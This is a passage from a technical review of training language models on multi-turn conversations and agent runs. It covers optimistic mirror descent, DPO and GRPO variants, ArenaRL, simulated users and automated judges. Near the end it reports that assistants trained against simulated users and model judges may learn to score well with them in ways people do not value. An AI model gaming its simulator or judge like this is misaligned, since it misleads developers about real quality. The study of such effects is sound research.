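Averaging policies also means averaging their frequencies. Suppose one version of the tutor always opens with its question, meets confused students in 30% of conversations, and always draws the bars for them. Another version asks the question 20% of the time, meets confused students in 6% of conversations, and never draws the bars. Their average meets confused students in 18% of conversations and draws the bars in 15%, so it draws the bars for a confused student with probability 83%, rather than the 50% we would get by averaging the two versions' probabilities. A tutor that picked one of the two versions at random before each lesson, with equal chances, would behave the same way.

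### Optimism

MPO responds to the current win rates, although the opponent will have changed by the next round. OMPO corrects for this by assuming that each win rate will change again by as much as it just did. Its forecast is the current win rate plus the latest change, or twice the current rate minus the previous one. With a single turn, the update is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp( η [ 2P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y ≻ π_{t−1}) ] ).

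The three tutoring styles start with equal shares, and η = 4. In the first round, OMPO has no previous one to learn from, so it makes the same update as MPO, which raises lectures to 43% and lowers the other two styles to 29% each. The table shows what OMPO forecasts next.

| Style | Win rate against the first policy | Win rate against the second policy | Forecast | Actual win rate against the third policy |
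|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 56.7% | 55.7% | 54.8% | 52.7% |
| Quiz | 46.7% | 42.9% | 39.2% | 40.2% |
| Discussion | 46.7% | 48.5% | 50.4% | 51.5% |

Every forecast is closer to the actual result than the current win rate is. Just before discussions start winning more than half the time, MPO would cut their share to 26%, while OMPO keeps it at 29%. Near the equilibrium, each round of MPO moves the shares about 8% further from it, while each round of OMPO brings them about 11% closer.

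In longer conversations, OMPO makes the same correction to the win rates at each turn and sums the results into a Q-function. The update then looks like MPO's. As with SPO, developers need only one copy of the model.

### How many updates the theory requires

Let ε be the largest number of extra wins that any opponent could gain against the averaged policy, compared with an even match. To reach a given ε, the theorems require at most

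16 H⁴ ln(1/π_min) / ε² updates for MPO, and

10 H ln(1/d_min) / (ηε) updates for OMPO.

Here π_min is the smallest probability that the starting policy assigns to any response, and d_min is the lowest frequency with which it reaches any combination of history and response. Making ε 10 times smaller takes 100 times as many updates with MPO but 10 times as many with OMPO.

Suppose a conversation has three turns, each with a thousand equally likely responses and ten equally likely replies. With η = 0.5 for OMPO, the bounds are as follows.

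| Error (ε) | MPO | OMPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 895,000 | 15,200 |
| 0.01 | 89.5 million | 152,000 |

Part of the gap between H⁴ and H arises because ε is the total error over a conversation, which can be as large as H. If we hold the error per turn constant instead, MPO's factor falls to H² and OMPO's disappears. But OMPO still depends on conversation length through ln(1/d_min), which grows because d_min shrinks with every added turn. In the example, ln(1/d_min) is 25, compared with 7 for a single turn.

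Both theorems are stated in terms of the number of updates, not conversations, and assume that the algorithm has exact win rates for every response at every history. Wu and colleagues could meet that condition only in small artificial tasks. They generated ten random gridworlds, in which a player moves among up to 100 squares and has two to ten possible actions. They measured exploitability, or how much the best opponent gains over an even match. OMPO brought it very close to zero in 100 updates, whereas MPO needed 2,000. These tests support the theory about optimism, but they don't show whether optimism helps when a language model has to estimate the win rates from a few samples.

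### Results on multi-turn chat

For the chat experiments, the researchers trained Mistral 7B for three rounds, with PairRM, a small preference model, as the judge. They tested the trained model on *MT-Bench-101* (2024), a benchmark of 1,388 dialogues with about three turns each. It covers 13 kinds of task, such as remembering an early detail or asking about an ambiguous request. Its developers tested 21 models and found that neither common alignment methods nor designs made for chat had clearly improved multi-turn abilities.

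GPT-4o mini rated each turn from 1 to 10, and the table gives the average scores. DPO and SPPO used comparisons of complete conversations, while Step-DPO, MPO and OMPO used comparisons of responses to the same conversation history.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.36 | 6.33 | 5.39 |
| SPPO | 6.48 | 6.54 | 6.58 |
| Step-DPO | 6.43 | 6.55 | 6.44 |
| MPO | 6.63 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
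| OMPO | as MPO | 6.74 | 6.78 |

The untrained model scored 6.22. OMPO's lead over MPO is only 0.04 points, and the paper doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs, so this experiment doesn't show that optimism helps language models. The gap between MPO and the other methods is larger.

Wu and colleagues do not explain why DPO collapsed in the third round. One possibility is that DPO keeps widening the gap between the probabilities of the winning and losing conversations, and can lower both in the process. SPPO and MPO instead have a target for each probability and stop adjusting it once it reaches that target.

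OMPO improved most at reformatting an earlier answer, where its score rose from 6.48 to 7.64. Its score for solving maths problems with the user fell from 4.46 to 4.31. Step-DPO did better on the two tasks that depend most on involving the user. Its best scores were 6.39 for clarifying instructions and 6.26 for keeping the user engaged, against 6.19 and 5.95 for OMPO after three rounds.

### How much planning the models learned

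The game defined above rewards a response for all the comparisons that follow it, but the main chat experiments did not. To save computation, Wu and colleagues estimated the Q-function from the current turn alone:

Q̂(x_h, y_h) = average over y'_h of P((x_h, y_h) ≻ (x_h, y'_h)).

This is a single-turn comparison. Because there is only one win rate to estimate, MPO's regression is essentially the same as SPPO's for single responses. The model therefore learned from its own conversation histories, which should reduce covariate shift, but it received no credit for a response that led to a better later turn. Training could favor such a response only if PairRM already preferred it when comparing the unfinished conversations.

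The comparison with Step-DPO fits this reading. Step-DPO used the same judge and also compared responses to the same history, so MPO's lead of about 0.2 points must come mainly from how it uses the judge's verdicts to update the model. The lead can't come from planning, because neither method took later turns into account.

In a separate test, the researchers did estimate the Q-function from the current turn and all later ones. The win rate against the original model was slightly higher for the first two rounds and about the same after the third. This test was a poor way to measure how much later turns matter, because the user's messages apparently came from the benchmark's prepared dialogues. If so, the user couldn't answer a clarifying question or complain about a confusing explanation, and a response could affect the rest of the conversation only through the model's later responses. In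 the clarifying-question and CollabLLM experiments, the simulated users did react, and later turns made a clear difference.

Another test compared feedback from the current turn with feedback from the end of the conversation only. After one round of MPO, the per-turn version scored 6.63 and the end-only version 6.46. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to noise, since neighbouring questions in these dialogues often have little to do with each other. GPT-4o mini also rated each turn separately, which favoured the per-turn version. The result supports per-turn feedback for what Laban and colleagues call episodic conversations, but not for a lesson or a negotiation, where the value of a response may become clear only at the end.

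The paper also does not describe a separate set of training conversations for this experiment. If the models were trained on the benchmark's own prompts, their scores overstate how well they would do on new prompts, though this would affect all the methods.

### Mathematics

A solution to a maths problem can count as a conversation in which each turn is one step of reasoning and the user says nothing. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2 7B on 10,795 problems and used a preference model derived from Llama 3 as the judge.

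| Method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 85.6% | 55.4% |
| Step-DPO, with GPT-4 locating the first error | 86.8% | 58.4% |
| Step-DPO, with the preference model | 87.5% | 56.2% |
| MPO | 87.3% | 57.9% |
| OMPO | 87.8% | 57.9% |

Without using GPT-4 or the correct answers, MPO and OMPO nearly matched the version of Step-DPO that used GPT-4 to find mistakes. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so each score on it has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and the ranking of the trained models on that test means little.

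Unlike in the chat experiments, the judge in these runs compared only finished solutions, because the researchers considered the final answer the most important part. When they tried both kinds of feedback, per-step and final feedback gave the same accuracy on GSM8K, and 57.2% and 57.3% respectively on MATH. This is surprising given their argument that comparing steps helps to find errors. Perhaps few solutions reached a right answer through a wrong step, or the preference model could not recognise such steps.

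None of the main language-model experiments therefore tests the full game. The chat models learned from one turn at a time, and the maths models learned from a comparison at the end. Only the extra chat test added up the comparisons over several turns.

### Convergence of the latest policy

OMPO's faster rate still applies to an average of policies, while developers normally keep only the latest one. MTPO guarantees that its latest policy converges, but at a slower rate. After t rounds, its bound on the KL divergence from the equilibrium is proportional to 1/t. The difference in win rates can be as large as the square root of that divergence, so the number of rounds needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε². MTPO also converges to a different equilibrium, because its game includes a penalty for deviating from the reference policy.

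Optimistic updates can make the latest policy converge too. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) cites a 2020 proof that the error shrinks by a constant factor each round in games where the payoff is linear in each player's choice and the choices satisfy linear constraints. The conversation game has this form when written in terms of occupancy measures, so the error of a closely related algorithm should shrink in the same way if the algorithm receives exact win rates for every option.

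In real training, we see win rates only for the responses that the model samples, and the known guarantees are then much weaker. For simple one-step games, a 2023 result gives an error proportional to T^(−1/8) after T rounds, so halving the error takes 256 times as many rounds. Later work improved on this, and at the T^(−1/4) rate in the 2026 paper's title, halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds.

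*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* proves that a language model's latest policy converges at a linear rate, but only for single responses. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) covers games of several steps in which players learn only from the actions they try. Players in such games usually see the same state, so its methods would probably need further work before they could apply to two private conversations. No published algorithm appears to combine OMPO's faster rate with a guarantee for the latest policy in whole conversations.

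## Tool-using agents trained on comparisons of whole task runs

A tool-using agent's runs can be far longer than a chat. The research agent in *MiroThinker* (MiroMind Team, 2025) can make up to 600 tool calls on one question. Tools often respond predictably, as when an interpreter runs code, though web pages change and connections fail. Many tasks have a known answer, so a program or a language model can check whether the final result is right.

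Where such a mark exists, comparing two runs adds little. If one is right and the other wrong, the marks already show which is better, and if both are right, a comparison based on correctness is a tie. In the game between two policies, if one succeeds in a share s of its runs and the other in a share s', and a tie counts as half a win, the first wins 1/2 + (s − s')/2 of the comparisons. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy is therefore the one that succeeds most often, which is also the objective of ordinary reinforcement learning.

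Most agent training seems to use rewards directly rather than comparisons between runs. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, write that many methods reward a whole run for its outcome. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, say the mainstream algorithms assume a verifiable reward. Both descriptions summarize earlier research rather than count training recipes. Some developers train on pairs of runs, but they often use the same scores to choose the pairs.

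### DPO on whole runs

MiroThinker's training has three stages: supervised fine-tuning on example runs, DPO, and reinforcement learning. For DPO, the developers pair a run that reaches the correct answer with a run on the same task that doesn't. The preferred run must be coherent and include an explicit plan, but the developers set no rules about the plan's length or the number of steps, because they found that such rules introduced biases and didn't suit every task. The rejected run must still give a valid final answer, and the developers discard runs with repeated, cut-off or malformed text. Without these filters, the model might mainly learn to avoid broken text.

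The developers apply the DPO loss to whole runs and add a supervised loss, weighted by λ, on the thoughts and tool calls in the preferred run. The supervised term is useful because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two runs' log-probabilities. Suppose α = 0.1, and training lowers the log-probability of the preferred run by 5 and that of the rejected run by 15. The DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31, although the preferred run is now about 150 times less likely. The supervised term rises by 5λ, penalizing this drop.

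The two runs usually have different histories after the first tool call, so unless the tools' replies are fully predictable, the loss also has the bias that Xiong and colleagues identified for chats.

The MiroMind team reports no separate result for the DPO stage. After reinforcement learning, the 30-billion-parameter model scored 8 to 10 points higher on average across four benchmarks than its supervised version, but DPO came between supervised training and reinforcement learning and may account for part of the gain. The later report *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (MiroMind Team, 2026) keeps the same recipe and also gives no separate figure for DPO.

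Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, measured whole-run DPO by itself. In their agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model plans each step and chooses among five tools. The current model makes four attempts at each question. An attempt scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus up to 0.05 for tool calls and up to 0.05 for turns, so a correct attempt always scores higher than a wrong one. The highest- and lowest-scoring attempts form the preference pair. When all four attempts are wrong, this rule still produces a pair, which trains the model to prefer wrong attempts that use fewer tool calls or turns.

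The table shows accuracy on three tests that require searching for information and on AIME24, a mathematics competition.

| Training | GAIA | 2Wiki | Bamboogle | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 60.0% | 58.4% | 16.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.3% | 32.7% | 30.4% | 3.3% |
| DPO on whole runs | 21.3% | 61.5% | 61.6% | 30.0% |
| Flow-GRPO | 33.1% | 77.2% | 69.6% | 40.0% |
| DPO on whole runs and matched steps | 36.2% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 43.3% |
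| The same, with more weight on hard pairs | 41.7% | 81.5% | 81.6% | 50.0% |

Whole-run DPO added only 1.5 to 4.1 points on the search tests. The larger rise on AIME24 is four more correct answers out of 30. Flow-GRPO, which rewards every step of a run based on the final result, scored 8 to 16 points higher than whole-run DPO.

### Scoring runs against their group

Flow-GRPO is a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs neither pairs nor a critic. The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward. It then assigns the result, called the advantage, to every turn in that run.

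Suppose an agent makes four attempts to find out when a museum's architect was born.

| Run | Turns | Answer | Reward | Advantage of every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Right | 1 | +0.5 |
| B | 5 | Right | 1 | +0.5 |
| C | 10 | Wrong | 0 | −0.5 |
| D | 20 | Wrong | 0 | −0.5 |

Training makes every response in A and B more likely and every response in C and D less likely. If only A had succeeded, its advantage would be +0.75 and the others' would be −0.25. If all four runs had succeeded or all had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the task. MiroThinker's formula only subtracts the group's average reward, while many versions of GRPO also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

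GRPO is similar to learning from comparisons. Truong and colleagues prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards, a simplified GRPO update is a weighted average over all pairs of one successful and one failed run. Here those pairs are A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D. DPO can use the same pairs but gives less weight to those the model already orders correctly. They conclude that DPO needs less compute because it avoids repeated sampling. But their method also samples four new runs per question, and whole-run DPO did clearly worse than Flow-GRPO in their table.

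Using the win-rate reward of Swamy and colleagues wouldn't change much either. If ties count as half a win, A and B each win 2.5 of their three comparisons, or 83%, and C and D each win 0.5, or 17%. The advantages are then ±0.33 instead of ±0.5. In any group of G runs, a successful run's win rate is G / (2(G − 1)) higher than a failed run's, however many runs succeed, so the win rate only rescales the advantages.

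### When failed runs are longer

To keep the model's input short, developers often make each turn of a run a separate training example. The museum task then produces 10 examples from successful runs and 30 from failed ones. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can distort training. If the software averages rewards over examples instead of runs, the average is 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the advantages become +0.75 for successes and −0.25 for failures. If it also averages the loss over examples or tokens, the failed runs get about three quarters of the weight. In one real pair of runs on a household task, the success took 14 turns and the failure took 50, and the failure got 79.5% of the weight.

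The two distortions can cancel. For the museum task, the table shows weight times advantage, assuming all turns are equally long. The last two columns show the success rates the researchers measured for Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks.

| Average reward taken over | Weight divided equally among | Push towards successes | Push against failures | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 3B |
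|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | Turns | 0.19 | 0.19 | 73.4% | 74.2% |
| Runs | Turns | 0.13 | 0.38 | 38.3% | 61.7% |
| Turns | Runs | 0.38 | 0.13 | 76.6% | 77.3% |
| Runs | Runs | 0.25 | 0.25 | 82.8% | 81.2% |

Correcting only the average made the results much worse, probably because the push against failures then far outweighed the push towards successes. Correcting both gave the best result.

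These figures come from one random seed, though the full correction also did better on average with two further seeds for the 3B model. The correction helps mainly when failures are much longer than successes. On WebShop, a simulated online shop where failures and successes have similar lengths, it raised the smaller model's success rate from 65.6% to 70.3% but lowered the larger model's from 64.8% to 57.0%.

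Long runs also finish last. MiroThinker's software starts an update once enough runs have finished and returns unfinished tasks to the queue, so difficult tasks can drop out of training for a while. The 2026 version gives long runs priority to prevent this.

### Good steps in failed runs

GRPO has the same credit-assignment problem as any method that gives every response the final score. If run D began with an excellent search and then misread a date, GRPO discourages both steps equally.

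GiGPO, an extension of GRPO, also compares steps that different runs took in the same situation. If B and D reached the same list of search results, and B opened the museum's website while D opened a forum, B's choice gets extra credit. Like REFUEL, GiGPO compares two ways of continuing from one point, but it relies on runs reaching that point by chance instead of replaying a run from there.

In the ALFWorld experiments, the 3B model's success rate was 88.3% with GiGPO and 74.2% with GRPO. Zhu and colleagues found less benefit. On FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes, GiGPO raised the share of problems that Qwen3 4B solved at least once in eight attempts from 72.4% to 76.5%. On three other tasks, that share changed by about a point or less. With Qwen3 8B, GiGPO did worse than GRPO on all four tasks. Exact repeats of a situation are probably common in a small simulated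 house or grid and rare on the open web.

Truong and colleagues also try to assign credit, using the matched steps in their table. Their algorithm pairs each step of the successful run with a similar step of the failed one and applies DPO to the pair. This raised accuracy on Bamboogle from 61.6% to 76.0%. But the algorithm always prefers the step from the successful run, even if the other step was just as good, and its matching rule favours pairs with the same action and tool, so better credit assignment may not explain the whole gain. With one comparison per run, learning slows once the model prefers the successful run overall, whereas separate comparisons keep correcting the pairs of steps it still ranks wrongly.

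The method in the last row of that table multiplies the loss for each pair by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gives to the correct order. A pair with p = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.01, and a pair with p = 0.5 gets 0.25. This weighting added another 5 to 7 points, but raising the exponent from 2 to 5 removed the gain.

MiroThinker is more cautious with failed runs. It discards those that failed only because of formatting or that repeated the same action in a loop. The 2026 version also adds a KL penalty on low-probability tokens in failed runs, so that training doesn't keep pushing their probabilities towards zero.

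### Ranking runs without a correct answer

No program can mark a travel plan or a research report as simply right or wrong. Developers can have a language model score each run, but *ArenaRL* describes how the scores become less useful for telling runs apart as the agent improves. The runs become similar, their scores bunch together (between 0.8 and 0.9, for example), and repeated scores of the same run vary about as much as scores of different runs. Dividing by the group's small standard deviation then magnifies this noise.

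The ArenaRL algorithm ranks runs by comparing them. The judge, a large Qwen model, reads two runs side by side, including their reasoning and tool calls, and gives each a score. It does this again in the opposite order to offset any bias towards the first or second position. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 would take 120 matches, so ArenaRL holds a knockout tournament:

1. The model produces one run by always choosing the most likely next token, and 15 others with some randomness.
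2. The judge compares each of the 15 with the first run, which gives a provisional ranking.
3. A knockout of 15 more matches starts by pairing high-ranked runs with low-ranked ones, so that the best don't eliminate each other early.
4. A run's final rank depends mainly on how far it got. The best of N runs has rank 0, and the reward is 1 − rank / (N − 1).

GRPO's usual calculation then turns these rewards into advantages. In a test with groups of eight, the knockout needed 14 matches and the full set of pairs needed 28. Travel-planning agents trained with the knockout beat reference runs from commercial models 32.5% of the time, almost as often as those trained with the full set of pairs (32.9%).

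The main experiments used Qwen3 8B, with larger groups for travel planning. The research win rates count only tasks where the agent produced a valid answer.

| Training | Travel planning, win rate | Research, win rate | Research, valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% |
| GRPO with a score for each run | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% |
| ArenaRL | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% |

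These gains are large, but they don't isolate the effect of ranking. The judge for GRPO saw only the final answers, while ArenaRL's judge also saw how the agent reached them. GRPO's research win rate is based on only 17 valid answers. One of the two test judges was also used in training, though people agreed with the automated verdicts 73.9% of the time. Amap, Alibaba's map service, whose staff took part in the research, reports that its "core business metric" rose from 69% to 80% on open-ended travel requests, but it doesn't define the metric.

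Ranking doesn't remove noise altogether. If 16 runs are equally good, chance decides their order, yet their rewards still range from 0 to 1.

When ArenaRL compares all pairs, it first calculates the share of other runs that each run beats, as Swamy and colleagues' SPO does. SPO uses that share as the reward, but ArenaRL bases its reward only on how the runs rank, so a narrow lead can count as much as a wide one. At an equilibrium, every response the policy gives wins half its comparisons on average, and the policy can't increase its SPO reward by changing, but a reward based on ranks can still favour some of these responses.

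The knockout departs further from SPO. Suppose report A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In a knockout among the three, whichever report sits out the first match wins, so the result depends on the draw. ArenaRL's stated aim is a more reliable training signal, not an equilibrium, and SPO's guarantee doesn't cover ArenaRL's use of ranks. Pref-GRPO, an image-generation method that *ArenaRL* cites, is closer to SPO because it bases its reward on win rates from all pairs. The difference matters less if the judge's preferences contain no cycles, because all these methods then favour the same best runs.

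ArenaRL also gives every turn in a run the same credit. *ArenaFlow* (2026) uses the same kind of knockout tournament but starts from the run's advantage and then distributes it within the run.

### What the training improves

Zhu and colleagues studied which abilities agents gain from reinforcement learning on whole runs. They put versions of a Qwen3 4B model from before and after GRPO training in the same situations, sampled 16 actions from each version, and compared the average quality of those actions. The trained version did better in only 46.8% of situations in a programming task and 42.8% in FrozenLake.

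The result reversed when the researchers inserted a mistake just before the decision. The trained model then chose better actions in 67.3% of programming situations and 65.7% of FrozenLake situations. It completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the untrained model, and 51.3% of the FrozenLake tasks, compared with 38.6%. Its advantage also grew towards the end of a run. Training mainly taught the model to recover from errors and keep going.

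Recovery takes extra turns. The table shows the percentage of tasks the 4B model solved at least once in eight attempts, with a quarter of the usual turn limit and with the full limit.

| Task | Turn limit | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with varied limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | Quarter | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 |
| | Full | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| Programming | Quarter | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 |
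| | Full | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| Calling software functions | Quarter | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| | Full | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| Database queries | Quarter | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 |
| | Full | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

With a quarter of the turns, ordinary GRPO did no better than the untrained model on any task. This may be partly because GRPO gives every turn equal credit. When an agent makes a mistake, corrects it and succeeds, GRPO rewards the mistake along with the correction. This is especially concerning when the agent can't undo an action, such as making a payment or deleting a database.

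Some of the apparent decline in step quality may, however, come from scoring steps without regard to how the model uses them. In the programming task, Zhu and colleagues scored each step by how many tests its code passed, but a version that prints intermediate values to locate a bug may fail those tests and still be the best next step. In FrozenLake, they scored each move by its value if the agent played perfectly afterwards, which can differ from its value given how the agent actually plays.

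The turn-limit results in the last column of the table don't depend on those step scores. The researchers varied the turn limit during training, from 10% to 100% of the maximum, and told the model how many turns remained. A run that exceeded its limit without finishing received no reward, so the model had less room to repair early mistakes. This method outscored ordinary GRPO by 5.8 to 8.9 points at a quarter of the maximum turns and by 0.6 to 2.2 points at the full maximum.

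MiroThinker's developers added a training stage before reinforcement learning to improve individual steps. In this stage, the model learns to write single plans, reasoning steps and summaries. The smaller 2026 model performed 16.7% better on average across five benchmarks than its predecessor of the same size, and used about 43% fewer rounds of interaction. Its training also changed in other ways, so the added stage may not explain the whole difference.

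## Simulated users, automated judges and the incentive to steer the user

A program can check a database query or run an agent's code, but it can't check whether a conversation went well. Training on whole conversations requires a user for the model to talk to and a judge to evaluate the result. In most of the experiments described so far, language models filled both roles.

Live users are rare in training because each update needs fresh conversations with the current policy. Even at one pair of conversations per step, the 50,000 training steps in the MTPO experiments would take 100,000 conversations, many of them with a half-trained model. *UserRL* (2025), which trains agents on simulated interactive tasks, used the open model Qwen3-32B as the simulated user because a commercial model would have cost too much at that scale.

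### How simulated users differ from people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of real and simulated users in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, which tests how an agent handles requests from airline and shop customers. A language model normally plays the customer from written instructions. The researchers gave the same instructions for 165 tasks to 451 people and 31 language models, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The table compares people's messages with GPT-4o's.

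| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once and rarely accused the agent of anything, which makes them easier to serve. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real people and more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. It completed fewer with four models trained specifically to imitate people than with real people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions. One of the four sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

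Prompting GPT-5 mini to behave more like the people in the data brought some of its habits closer to human ones, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

The participants were also playing a part, and had no money or travel plans at stake. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a simulated customer can't decide against the purchase, because the instructions fix the goal. Permission to leave may not be enough to make the simulation realistic. In ConvApparel, a Google collection of 4,146 shopping conversations that the paper discusses, a simulator told to quit if it became too annoyed still differed from real shoppers.

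In the earlier example, the strong meeting assistant should ask a clarifying question if every user answers. But if a fifth of real users leave when they get a question, success after asking falls from 90% to 72%, and asking wins only 47.4% of comparisons instead of 54.2%. Acting directly is better once more than about one user in eight leaves, but training with a simulated user who always answers would still teach the assistant to ask.

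*UserRL* includes a small test in which five doctoral students replaced the simulated user in two guessing games. The models tended to do better with the students than with the simulator, though the students sometimes gave hints even though they were told not to reveal the answers.

### What a policy learns from its simulator

A policy trained with one simulator learns whatever earns a high reward with that simulator. If the simulated user supplies every missing detail whenever the assistant says "Tell me more", the assistant can earn a high reward without learning to ask precise questions. Predictable replies also narrow the range of conversation histories, so the policy is rarely trained on the confused or impatient messages that real users send. This is another source of covariate shift, and training on the model's own responses doesn't remove it.

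To measure the effect, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant with different simulated users. One simulator was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on what real people wrote in WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. Two other language models scored each finished conversation, and their scores were the reward. The table shows average scores out of 100 in new conversations.

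| Simulated user in the test | Assistant before training | Trained with the role-playing user | Trained with the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants look equally good when tested with the role-playing user, which is the usual way developers test such models. With the other two simulators, the assistant trained on role-play scores almost 10 points lower than the other assistant.

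Suh and colleagues then had 283 people write a blog post, story or personal statement with two of the assistants side by side. The assistant trained with the role-playing user beat the untrained one 50.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%). The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user beat the untrained one 58.1% of the time and the one trained with the role-playing user 57.3% of the time.

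Training with the role-playing user therefore raised scores by 20 points with that user and by 12 points with the other simulators, but people noticed no improvement. The simulator may not be the only cause of this discrepancy. The same kind of judge supplied both the reward and the scores in the table, so the assistant may also have learned to score well with those judges in ways that people didn't value. The human study covered only writing tasks, and participants compared two responses at every turn and continued from the one they preferred, so they never compared two complete conversations.

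Training with a larger fine-tuned simulator produced a better assistant, but training with a larger role-playing model did not. On WildBench, a test built from real requests, the assistant trained with a 7-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator beat the untrained assistant 67.9% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the one trained with a 32-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator. The choice of simulator mattered most for creative writing, role-play and editing, and made no significant difference in maths and programming.

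Two papers from October 2026 continue this work. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a 9-billion-parameter simulator on human conversations, then uses reinforcement learning to teach it 13 realistic habits. Agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with each of nine simulated users. This makes it less likely that they had only adapted to one simulator, but the comparison included no real users. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) compares agents trained with simulators of 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Partway through training, each agent did better with the simulator it was trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points, but the pattern had disappeared by the end and the differences were within the noise. Showing that a policy has overfitted to its simulator therefore requires repeated training runs.

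### How accurately judges compare conversations

Few preference datasets contain pairs of conversations that differ at more than one turn, partly because people take so long to compare them. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generates such pairs automatically by having a language model continue a real conversation in two versions. In the better version, the model answers each of the user's messages. In the worse version, it first rewrites each message as a related but different request, which doesn't appear in the conversation, and answers that instead, so its responses are fluent but don't address what the user asked.

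The researchers added 31,000 such pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B. On RewardBench, which mostly tests judgements of single responses, accuracy rose from 85.7% to 87.2%. Most of the gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 78.6% to 82.5%.

To test the reward model on conversations, Li and colleagues had it pick the best of two, four or eight candidate responses at each of three turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the resulting conversations to those chosen by a reward model trained without the extra pairs. But Gemini had also written those pairs and played the user in the test, so the new reward model may have become better at judging conversations or only better at imitating Gemini. The test did not measure agreement with people, which would help to distinguish the two.

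*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on pairs of conversations in which the better one is known by construction. GPT-5.5 writes two conversations about the same document and puts a single flaw in one turn of one of them. For example, when the user asks about something the document doesn't cover, the assistant admits this in one conversation and invents an answer in the other. A judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, finds the flawed turn and names the type of flaw.

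The 21 judges' Elo ratings ranged from 762 for gpt-oss-20b to 1959 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With that gap, if a pair is so hard that gpt-oss-20b gets it right 1% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro gets it right about 91% of the time. Many of the judges in the training experiments, such as Flan-T5 XL and PairRM, are smaller and older than gpt-oss-20b.

One of the test's seven types of flaw is answering an ambiguous question without asking what the user means. The weakest judges applied this label about 15 percentage points less often than the flaw occurred, and often labelled it evasion instead. A judge like this is poorly suited to training a model to ask clarifying questions, even if the judge reads the whole conversation.

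Judges also ranked higher on tests they had written themselves. GPT-5.5 ranked second on its own test but fell to seventh on the one Claude Opus 4.7 wrote, while Opus rose from eleventh to third. In self-play, a judge from the same family as the policy could have a similar bias. Four attempts at better instructions did not raise Opus to its predecessor's level. A manual check of 120 test pairs also found 17 with wrong or ambiguous labels, mostly among the hardest pairs.

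An automated judge's accuracy depends heavily on how different the two conversations are. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini scored how closely simulated conversations matched a real user's behaviour, and the researchers labelled 100 pairs. They agreed with the model on 97.4% of pairs whose scores differed by at least three points, but on only 80.5% of those that differed by one. Self-play compares two conversations from the same policy, so many of its comparisons are likely to be close.

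The order in which a judge reads two conversations can also affect its preference. Suppose it prefers conversation A 70% of the time when A comes first and 50% of the time when A comes second. This violates MTPO's assumption that order doesn't matter. Li and colleagues judged each pair in both orders and averaged the results, which would give 60% here and restore the symmetry, but requires twice as many judgements. Tang and colleagues instead randomised the order, and instructed the generator to keep the flawed turn about as long as the others.

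Swapping the order doesn't correct a preference for length, because the longer conversation is longer in either position. Li and colleagues told their judge to ignore length, but it may still have favored longer conversations. These precautions make the tests fairer, but they don't show how large the two effects are for whole conversations, or whether they grow with the number of turns.

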